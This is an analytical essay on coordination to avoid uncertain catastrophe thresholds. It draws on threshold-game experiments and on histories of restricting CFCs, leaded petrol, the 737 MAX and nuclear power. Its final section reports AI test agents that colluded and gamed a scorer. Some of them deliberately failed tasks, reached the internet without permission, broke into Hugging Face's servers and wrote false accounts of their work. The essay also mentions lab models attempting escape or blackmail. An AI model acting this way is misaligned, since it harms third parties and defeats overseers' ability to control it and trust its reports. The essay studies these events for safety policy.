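In theory, cooperation should break down when the expected loss falls below €0.95, which happens when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. The groups' behaviour changed sharply at about that point. With a range of 145 to 155 chips, even the six groups that fell short of complete safety had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but no group avoided it when the range was 140 to 160.

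The results for the narrowest and widest versions match those of the 2012 study so exactly that they probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is from the three versions in between. Those three involved only 30 groups, but the difference in results between the 145–155 and 140–160 versions is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Later experiments found that uncertainty harms cooperation less when people play repeatedly. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold and that uncertainty generally made success less likely. Groups of six played ten rounds and could make proposals and pledges. Even when the threshold could be anything from nothing to the group's entire starting money, groups gave enough to have about a 42% chance of avoiding the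 loss.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) calculated the 42% figure in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which repeated the experiment with 240 people in Australia. Each player had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two sets of groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

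| Information about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway through | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway through | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of avoiding the loss was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only ten groups of each kind. The less precise warning had no measurable effect, although it ruled out 70% of the original range.

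Even among the groups with the precise warning, only two of the ten guaranteed their safety, which cost $132, or $22 per player. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and so accepted an even chance of disaster to save $2 each.

In the versions of the game described above, players knew the odds of each possible threshold, but nobody knows those odds for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies that compared games with known and unknown odds. Some found that groups did worse when they didn't know the odds, and others found no significant difference.

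### Why people may wait for an alarm

Even people privately convinced of a danger may hesitate to be the first to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made this argument in 2017 in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke came into the room.

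Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. A Macmillan psychology textbook also gives both figures. When three real students sat together, at least one reported the smoke 38% of the time, according to *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, that figure would have been about 98%. Only eight groups of three took part, and in five of them nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

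Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each student tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and sees people who appear calm for the same reason. A second cause, according to *Bystander Apathy*, is that everyone hopes somebody else will take the trouble to act.

On this account, a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly by making it socially safe to leave. Most alarms are false, so an alarm may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it. This can create common knowledge that it is time to act, so nobody looks foolish for walking out, even if the alarm barely changes anyone's estimate of the danger.

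Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AGI. Even experts often fail to see an invention coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. People outside the leading team know even less. They can also explain away each new achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that experts would keep arguing about whether AGI was close until somebody built it.

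He offered a way for people to check their own motives. Someone who thinks a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on should imagine that everyone else also believes in that chance and considers action appropriate. If acting then feels much easier, the person was hesitating because of other people's opinions, not the evidence.

Yudkowsky's forecast has held up only in part. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep ridiculing fears of catastrophe until very near the end. By September 2026, the heads of several leading developers were asking for a coordinated slowdown, so an executive who admits to being worried is no longer unusual. But Jensen Huang and Donald Trump still dismiss the danger, and the developers that asked for a slowdown have kept competing. Embarrassment may once have been the main obstacle for these companies, but it probably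 matters less now than the fear of losing to a rival.

Katja Grace disputed the fire alarm comparison in a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, arguing that alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by passive actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was ringing. Grace also mentioned a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Britain that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some accounts say they stayed to finish their meals or pay their bills, though Grace was unsure how well the evidence supports this.

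Grace thinks an alarm helps mostly by giving a cautious person something to point to. Someone who says "the alarm is ringing" doesn't have to defend their own judgement as much as someone who says they smell smoke. Evidence about AI can gradually make it easier to speak up in the same way. Citing a survey is easier than confessing a personal fear, and in one survey the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. On this view, social pressure slows the growth of concern but doesn't stop it. Concern still grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow.

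The change in what AI executives say in public looks more like Grace's gradual process than a single alarm. But one reader of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster without something to create common knowledge, and gave Covid-19, the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor as counterexamples. The objection is serious for AI because a response that begins only after the disaster may be useless.

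A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If that is right, an ambiguous event could serve as an alarm for AI if people had agreed beforehand how to respond to it. Without such an agreement, even a dramatic incident may leave each company watching the others, a possibility that the events of 2026 tested.

### How far these results apply to AI developers

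AI developers know much less about their danger threshold than the students knew about theirs. The students could count chips and all saw the same range, while developers don't agree on what to count. The threshold might depend on a model's skill at AI research, its ability to deceive people, the number of copies in use or some combination of these. It could also move, since better safety research would let people handle more capable models. Even Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold the company itself had defined.

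Even a developer without rivals can move into danger by small steps if it doesn't know which improvement to its models would cause a catastrophe. Suppose each improvement lets it pay shareholders $20 billion, and a catastrophe would destroy the company, which is worth $1 trillion. If the developer knew that the fifth improvement would cause a catastrophe, it would stop after the fourth. But if the catastrophe is equally likely to come with any of the next 100 improvements, the next one carries a 1% risk and an expected loss of $10 billion. That is less than the $20 billion gain, so the developer goes ahead.

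Each safe improvement makes the next one riskier, because fewer possibilities remain. When 50 are left, the next improvement carries a 2% risk, and its expected loss equals its gain. A developer that weighs only the next improvement would stop there, having already taken a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the harm took years to appear, the developer would learn nothing from apparently safe improvements. Each new one would still seem to add only a 1% risk, so the developer would continue until catastrophe was certain. A developer that also counted the lives of everyone outside the company would stop much sooner.

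Barrett's model also assumes that countries' efforts add up, so one country can make up for another's failure. This may not be true of restraint in AI. If the danger depends on the most capable model, four careful developers can't compensate for a fifth that builds a dangerous one. Barrett's treaty would then lose its way of punishing a company that left, because there would be no shortfall for that company to fill. But a developer that raced alone would know that it had caused any catastrophe, and couldn't tell itself that its share was too small to matter.

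Coordination is also easier for frontier developers than for the countries in a climate treaty because there are only a handful of developers, compared with nearly 200 countries. In Barrett's model, the gap between what is best for the group and what each member will do on its own widens as the group grows. In computer simulations of Milinski's game, smaller groups began to contribute at lower levels of risk. But having few developers only makes it easier for them to protect one another. It doesn't make them count the losses of the billions of people outside the industry. In the experiments, by contrast, the people who caused the loss were the ones who bore it.

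Developers also deal with one another for years, so they can see whether a rival keeps its word before they take the next step. They are therefore more like the groups in the ten-round games, which did fairly well despite an uncertain threshold, than like the students who bought chips only once. This advantage depends on how much developers can see of what their rivals do. A developer can hide a training run, whereas Hurlstone and colleagues showed the whole group each player's contribution after every round.

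A larger possible loss may do more than anything else to help developers cooperate, provided they believe in it. In the poker-chip game, players who stood to lose €15 could still cooperate when the threshold was uncertain over a range of about 16 chips. If they had stood to lose €150, the same formula would have allowed a range of about 158 chips, which is wider than the 100-to-200 range in which every group failed. So the experiments don't show that developers must know the danger threshold to within 10%. An executive who expects a catastrophe to kill them and their family has reason to hold back even if they are very unsure where the threshold lies, but one who doubts that there is any threshold won't hold back, however bad the catastrophe would be.

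If fear of crossing the threshold is too weak to keep members in an agreement, they can add a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so each country wanted to join if it expected the others to. AI developers depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, so a similar penalty might work on them if governments were willing to impose it. The penalty would apply to any developer that broke the agreed limit, even if nobody knew how far that limit was from the real danger.

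Better tests of AI models could narrow the range of possible thresholds, but a more precise warning may come too late. Barrett points out that scientists can detect a climate threshold only when it is close, and by then stopping in time is expensive or impossible. The same may be true of AI, since testers are likely to learn most about the danger from the models nearest to it.

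## How societies have given up other valuable but dangerous products

Players in the threshold experiments could lose at most a few tens of euros or dollars. The makers of refrigerants, petrol additives, airliners and nuclear reactors had billions at stake, yet at least some governments eventually restricted each of these products. Their histories give an idea of how much evidence people needed, how long they took to act and what made action affordable.

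These cases are not a random sample. Someone eventually acted in every case, so they leave out products whose makers permanently fought off restrictions, and we can't use them to estimate how often societies restrain a dangerous product. Comparisons within a case are more informative, such as between two countries that reacted differently to the same accident.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation, though nobody had yet observed any such loss of ozone.

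The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health. It asked for two or three years to do the research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy. Consumers didn't wait for the research, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the household brand Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in its spray cans in 1975 and others followed, before federal agencies acted against most aerosol uses.

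European governments refused to copy the American ban on CFCs in aerosols, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the fall in aerosols. The United States had acted alone and lost market share for only a temporary reduction in CFC use, roughly as we would expect from the general argument about AI.

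The evidence then seemed to weaken. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. The company had already found some substitutes, but customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were legal. DuPont later said it had wanted regulators to wait because the theory predicted only gradual losses, which seemed to leave time for research.

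In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which had opened much faster than models had predicted. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it. Even so, DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, and a year later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible did not come until weeks after the signing.

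In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, three weeks after its chairman had refused to halt production. The company sold $600 million worth of CFCs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

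DuPont said it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. CFCs had become a poor business, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers would barely notice the higher cost. But nobody would buy the substitutes until governments restricted CFCs.

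The timing suggests that the prospect of profit from substitutes was not enough to make DuPont support limits on CFCs. The company had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s, but it supported international limits only after the ozone hole had made strict American rules look inevitable. Substitutes then gave it a profitable way to respond to the threat of regulation.

### Leaded petrol

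In 1922 Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. That October, four months before the fuel went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", according to Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?*. When the Surgeon General asked about safety, Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

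In October 1924, lead poisoning killed five of the 49 workers at a processing plant in New Jersey and made 35 others seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. In May 1925, at the end of a national conference on the danger, the manufacturer suspended production. Americans had stopped making a valuable product little more than two years after its launch.

Leaded petrol returned to sale because a committee of scientists, after seven months and a study of 252 workers, found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee warned that longer use might reveal harm it couldn't yet detect, and urged Congress to pay for more research. Congress didn't, and for decades industry-paid scientists did most of the research. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using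 leaded petrol before the public noticed.

Companies had also influenced the early evidence. General Motors funded the government's first safety study, and the manufacturer obtained a veto over what the researchers published. Emery Hayhurst, a respected health official and undisclosed consultant to the industry, wrote an unsigned journal editorial vouching for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol (Rosner, 2026). In private, Hayhurst sympathised with a colleague who wanted lead out of petrol, but thought such restrictions would hold back progress when the country had to "survive among the nations".

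The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which Congress and the president had created three years earlier, set the first binding national limits on lead in petrol in 1973. The evidence that this lead harmed children was still disputed, but the agency interpreted the law as allowing it to act without irrefutable proof. Opponents warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, report in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that only one refinery closed, and that it was small and old.

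By then, carmakers had their own reason to want lead-free fuel. They were about to fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet separate limits on exhaust fumes, and lead would ruin the converters. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol in other ways, though at some cost. According to EPA (1996), leaded petrol made up only 0.6% of petrol sales in America by 1995, and a ban on selling it for road vehicles took effect the next year.

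In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that Algeria became the last to stop, in July 2021, and cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. After the first warning, the world took 99 years to stop using it completely, even though most of the victims lived in the countries that burned the fuel.

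### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). In October 2018 a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The rest of the fleet kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

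China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day. European regulators followed on 12 March, FlightGlobal reported. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a day after its head had said there was no basis for doing so. He changed his position after evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the crashes, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

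One MAX crash could easily have been due to bad luck or poor maintenance, but a second so soon afterward was much more alarming because it pointed to a fault in the design. Suppose an ordinary modern airliner has a fatal crash once in three million flights. The MAX was making about 1,200 flights a day in early March, according to Good Morning America (2019), so it made at most about 158,000 flights in the 132 days between the crashes. The chance of an ordinary airliner crashing in that many flights is about 5%.

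Regulators could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX fleet after the first crash while they investigated. In an earlier report, quoted by Good Morning America, the House committee wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" by letting it keep flying.

Each country could protect people in its own airspace by grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, without waiting for anyone else, and most had no aircraft manufacturer to protect. The United States, Boeing's home country, acted last. Airlines could use other aircraft, and everyone expected the grounding to be temporary. It lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the faulty flight-control software.

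### Nuclear power

The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) were reported worldwide, but AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) shows that countries drew very different conclusions from them.

France turned to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973, without a public or parliamentary debate, and kept it after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 2023 it still got 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, calling the phase-out a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, but 94% of voters rejected the plan a few months after Fukushima.

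After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors, which had supplied about a fifth of its electricity, and shut the last in April 2023. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. A study cited by AI Impacts estimated that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefits, mainly less waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

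The United States almost stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to abandon nuclear power. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes during construction. By early 2023, American companies had built only two reactors begun after 1978, and were still bringing them into service. The Three Mile Island accident explains at most part of this decline, since costs had started rising about a decade earlier. AI Impacts estimates that getting a fifth of American electricity from cheaply built reactors instead of coal would save about $16 billion a year and prevent up to 20,000 early deaths.

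Nuclear accidents had the most effect where opponents had already organised. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had produced a political party that had served in government, while protests in France were large but achieved much less. Dependence on nuclear power probably mattered too, since Italy had four plants to replace, whereas France would have had to replace most of its power supply.

Restraint can also weaken when a product becomes more valuable. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart by 2028 (Undark, 2024). By early 2025 the American government was calling for a nuclear "renaissance", according to the Carnegie Endowment.

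### Comparing the four cases

| Product | Value at stake | First credible evidence of danger | Triggering event | Binding action | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | $8 billion a year in the US, by the industry's estimate | 1974 hypothesis | Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Related chemicals at 5–10 times the price |
| Leaded petrol | No good estimate, but almost all petrol contained lead by the 1970s | Warnings in 1922, deaths in 1924 | For the lasting limits, no single event | US limits in 1973, last country in 2021 | Better-refined petrol |
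| Boeing 737 MAX | About $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing | First crash, October 2018 | Second crash, March 2019 | Groundings within three days | Older 737s and Airbus aircraft |
| Nuclear power | About $16 billion a year in the US | Known from the start, with protests from the early 1960s | Accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 | Italy by 1990, Germany by 2023, none in France | Coal, gas and later renewables |

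In these cases, stronger evidence did not reliably bring faster action. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and Germany gave up nuclear power after an accident whose radiation killed very few people. Leaded petrol killed workers in its second year on sale, yet Americans used it for another seven decades. A larger danger did not always bring a stronger response either. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, but its victims die one at a time, of diseases with other possible causes.

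In these cases, societies gave up one way of providing refrigeration, driving, flying or electricity, but kept all four. For AI, the closest equivalent is to stop training more capable models while continuing to sell the present ones, much as airlines went back to older aircraft. Withdrawing all AI assistants would be more like giving up refrigeration, and the four cases give little reason to expect that.

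### Restraint before any disaster

Biologists restricted a technology before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments judged riskier, but continued to rule out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines, and researchers who ignored them could lose their grants.

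The pause lasted only months, and hardly anyone was yet selling products made with the technique. The researchers also belonged to a small community and knew one another's work. AI developers were perhaps in a similar position before 2020, but they now have investors and customers who expect new models.

Human reproductive cloning is a longer-lasting example. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no country is known to have cloned a person, even though no worldwide treaty forbids it. Grace points out that cloning or genetically altering people could make a country more competitive, and that countries have mostly held back without any explicit agreement. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of embryos that became babies, China imprisoned him. But few people want to buy a clone, and a government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage, whereas an AI model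 can start earning money the day it is released.

AI Impacts, the research group Grace wrote for, has looked for similar cases, which it calls "resisted technological temptations." In these cases, somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

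Geoengineering means altering the climate on purpose, for example by releasing particles that reflect sunlight. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount. Climate scientists long treated the subject as taboo, and small campaign groups have stopped even modest experiments. But the taboo depended on a few respected people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

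Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but researchers ran no such trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by other means. AI Impacts attributes this partly to ethics boards' incentives, since people blame the boards if a volunteer dies but not if thousands die because of a delay. The rules on human research grew out of past scandals, including a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, that left men with syphilis untreated, so they are weaker evidence than geoengineering that people can show restraint before any disaster.

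### Katja Grace's case that slowing down is feasible

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace uses examples like these to dispute the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable. Grace also lists fracking, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are "feebler than commonly thought".

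Even technologies that nobody opposes can advance slowly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace argues that economic pressure can't be overwhelming if penicillin went undeveloped for 11 years despite such an obvious need.

Grace also observes that countries with different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies, which suggests that rivalry doesn't always override caution. A measure can be worthwhile even if it is temporary or doesn't stop every dangerous project. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as no delay.

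One objection is that most of these technologies had close substitutes or weaker commercial demand than AI. AI Impacts' biggest reason to doubt that its own cases show people resisting a strong temptation is that a technology may be worth trillions to society without offering any company much profit. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which an electricity company can't charge for. It is also unclear whether vaccine makers would have earned much more by finishing two months earlier. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

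The sums involved support this reply. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about as much every nine days as DuPont earned from CFCs in a year, after adjusting for inflation. The CFC industry claimed to contribute $8 billion, about half a percent of the American economy in 1975, whereas spending on AI equipment alone may reach 2.5% in 2027. Penicillin is also a poor comparison for AI today, because hardly anyone saw its value in 1928, while investors have no doubt about AI's.

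Leaded petrol is a partial answer to the reply. Some of the largest companies in the world sold it and nearly every driver used it, but governments still got rid of it. Strong demand delayed the restrictions for half a century. The case supports Grace's claim that societies can restrain a profitable product, but it offers little reassurance to people who think they must do so within a few years.

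### What made action more likely

Companies that stood to gain from restrictions made a large difference. DuPont could sell the substitutes for CFCs, and carmakers needed unleaded fuel. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such "coalitions of the green and the greedy", because rules rarely hurt every company equally. Strict safety rules for AI might favour a developer that could meet them before its rivals. But DuPont's substitutes removed most of the danger, whereas a developer could profit from safety rules that did little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

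Action was also easier when a country could protect itself. Grounding the MAX made the skies over China safer regardless of what the United States did. When the United States acted alone on CFCs in the 1970s, its own citizens became hardly any safer. Loss of control over AI resembles the CFC problem in this respect, and is also harder to prevent through partial restraint. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents half of them from being built removes about half the risk. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restraint as successful as the world's restraint on nuclear power would still not be enough.

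Secrecy makes rules harder to enforce. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant long before it is finished, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. On the other hand, only a handful of companies can train frontier models, and CFCs were easier for governments to phase out because few companies produced them.

Dangerous products were easier to give up early. A halt to leaded petrol in 1925 inconvenienced few drivers, but by the 1970s engines and refineries across the world depended on it. The scientists who reviewed the fuel in 1925 knew that their evidence was incomplete, and let sales resume while they waited for more. People already depend on AI assistants more than they depended on recombinant DNA when biologists met at Asilomar, though perhaps not yet as much as drivers came to depend on leaded petrol.

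Finally, almost everyone survived the events that led to action and could respond to them. The ozone hole formed over Antarctica, where few people live, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. People could learn from these harms because each was small compared with what might have followed. A society that waits for similar proof about AI is relying on the first serious failure being small enough to survive and clear enough that its cause can't be explained away.

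## Warnings from AI itself and the response to the Hugging Face incident

People who think advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether it will first fail in a way that is both survivable and clear. Some of them thought it had done so in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, six rival companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. But by early December neither the companies nor any government had set a binding joint limit on how fast developers make AI more capable.

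### Learning from early failures

Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that people should see AI systems fail in strange ways well before the failures become catastrophic. His argument depends on weak systems being clumsy. A weak system that deceives people will probably do it badly, and somebody will notice. The developer can then look for the cause while little is at stake and build the next system differently.

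Developers have sometimes learned in this way. In a series of cases up to 2025, chatbots fed the delusions of vulnerable users, some of whom killed themselves. The evaluation group Transluce has since tested several generations of chatbots on hundreds of thousands of simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Claude and Google's Gemini improved by similar amounts, though xAI's Grok 4.5 still encouraged delusions 36% of the time. The chatbots' failures in the earlier cases had identifiable victims and led to lawsuits, so developers had a strong commercial reason to fix them.

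Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that engineers can learn from disasters. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a 1967 launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable cause, and six of the seven crews they later sent to land on the Moon did so.

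Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn as well as NASA did. Developers train models instead of assembling them from parts they understand, so when a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares cited chatbots' flattery of delusional users as a fault that developers had failed to remove. Transluce's results suggest that retraining can make a fault much less common even when nobody fully understands it. But a 6% failure rate is high when a fault could kill someone, and it would be far too high if the fault could cause human extinction.

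### Why a warning might change nothing

An event can reveal a danger without leading anyone to limit it. To lead to limits, it has to happen while there is still time to act and be sudden and vivid enough for people to notice. It also has to surprise them, because people rarely change their minds over something they already expected. They need to be able to trace it to AI, and it has to make them want slower AI development rather than faster. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready.

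Several disasters that people imagine as warning shots would fail at least one of these tests. If a terrorist used an AI assistant to design a virus, investigators might never prove that AI had helped, just as scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from. Doctors would also want the best available AI to help develop a vaccine. If an army showed that AI made its drones almost unbeatable, other armies would want the same software. An attack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but many people would respond by buying AI to defend the grid.

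Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI might not make people afraid of a much stronger one. After a terrorist attack, for example, developers could argue that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they needed to build better AI quickly to protect everyone. A superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy takeover attempt that gave people a chance to stop it, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system.

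Failures by weaker systems are easy to dismiss. By 2025, models had tried to escape or blackmail their operators in laboratory tests, but only some of the time and in contrived scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public reaction as a collective shrug. They expect each slightly more competent attempt to seem like old news, until one succeeds. They also expect that experts will never agree on what any single incident means, partly because developers have reasons to play down alarming evidence, even to themselves.

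Experts could also disagree without any bias. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Both believe that a certain kind of incident is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. When such an incident happens, the first expert's estimate should rise to 75%, but the second's should rise only to about 3%. They agree about the strength of the evidence, but their estimates are now about 72 percentage points apart instead of 49.

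The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that even a very large disaster might not persuade sceptics. They brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and said they would raise it only to 0.25% if a series of escalating AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage.

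Shocks don't reliably produce sensible policy either. Experts can't rule out that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, but governments have not agreed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. If the same is true of AI, an incident would mainly help people who already knew what they wanted to do.

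### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, for the most part, from one another. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents made contact with each other and worked together to cheat on the tests. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own tests four days later and admitted this publicly on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

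OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers took no payment and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. They found that the agents had learned to produce correct answers to the tests within hours, but wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. Some deliberately failed their tests so that the others could learn how the scorer worked.

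In several respects, this was the visible early failure that Garfinkel expected. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated in language people could read and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could also identify some of the causes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible. It also calculated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

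But OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how significant this was. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about early signs therefore applied even at a company that employs many safety researchers.

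There was also some evidence that agents may become harder to catch. More than 7% of the records contained false accounts of what an agent had done. These were small tests, easy for a human reader to spot and meant to fool the scorer, but the same methods could mislead people. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but, as Mother Jones reported, weren't confident they would have noticed.

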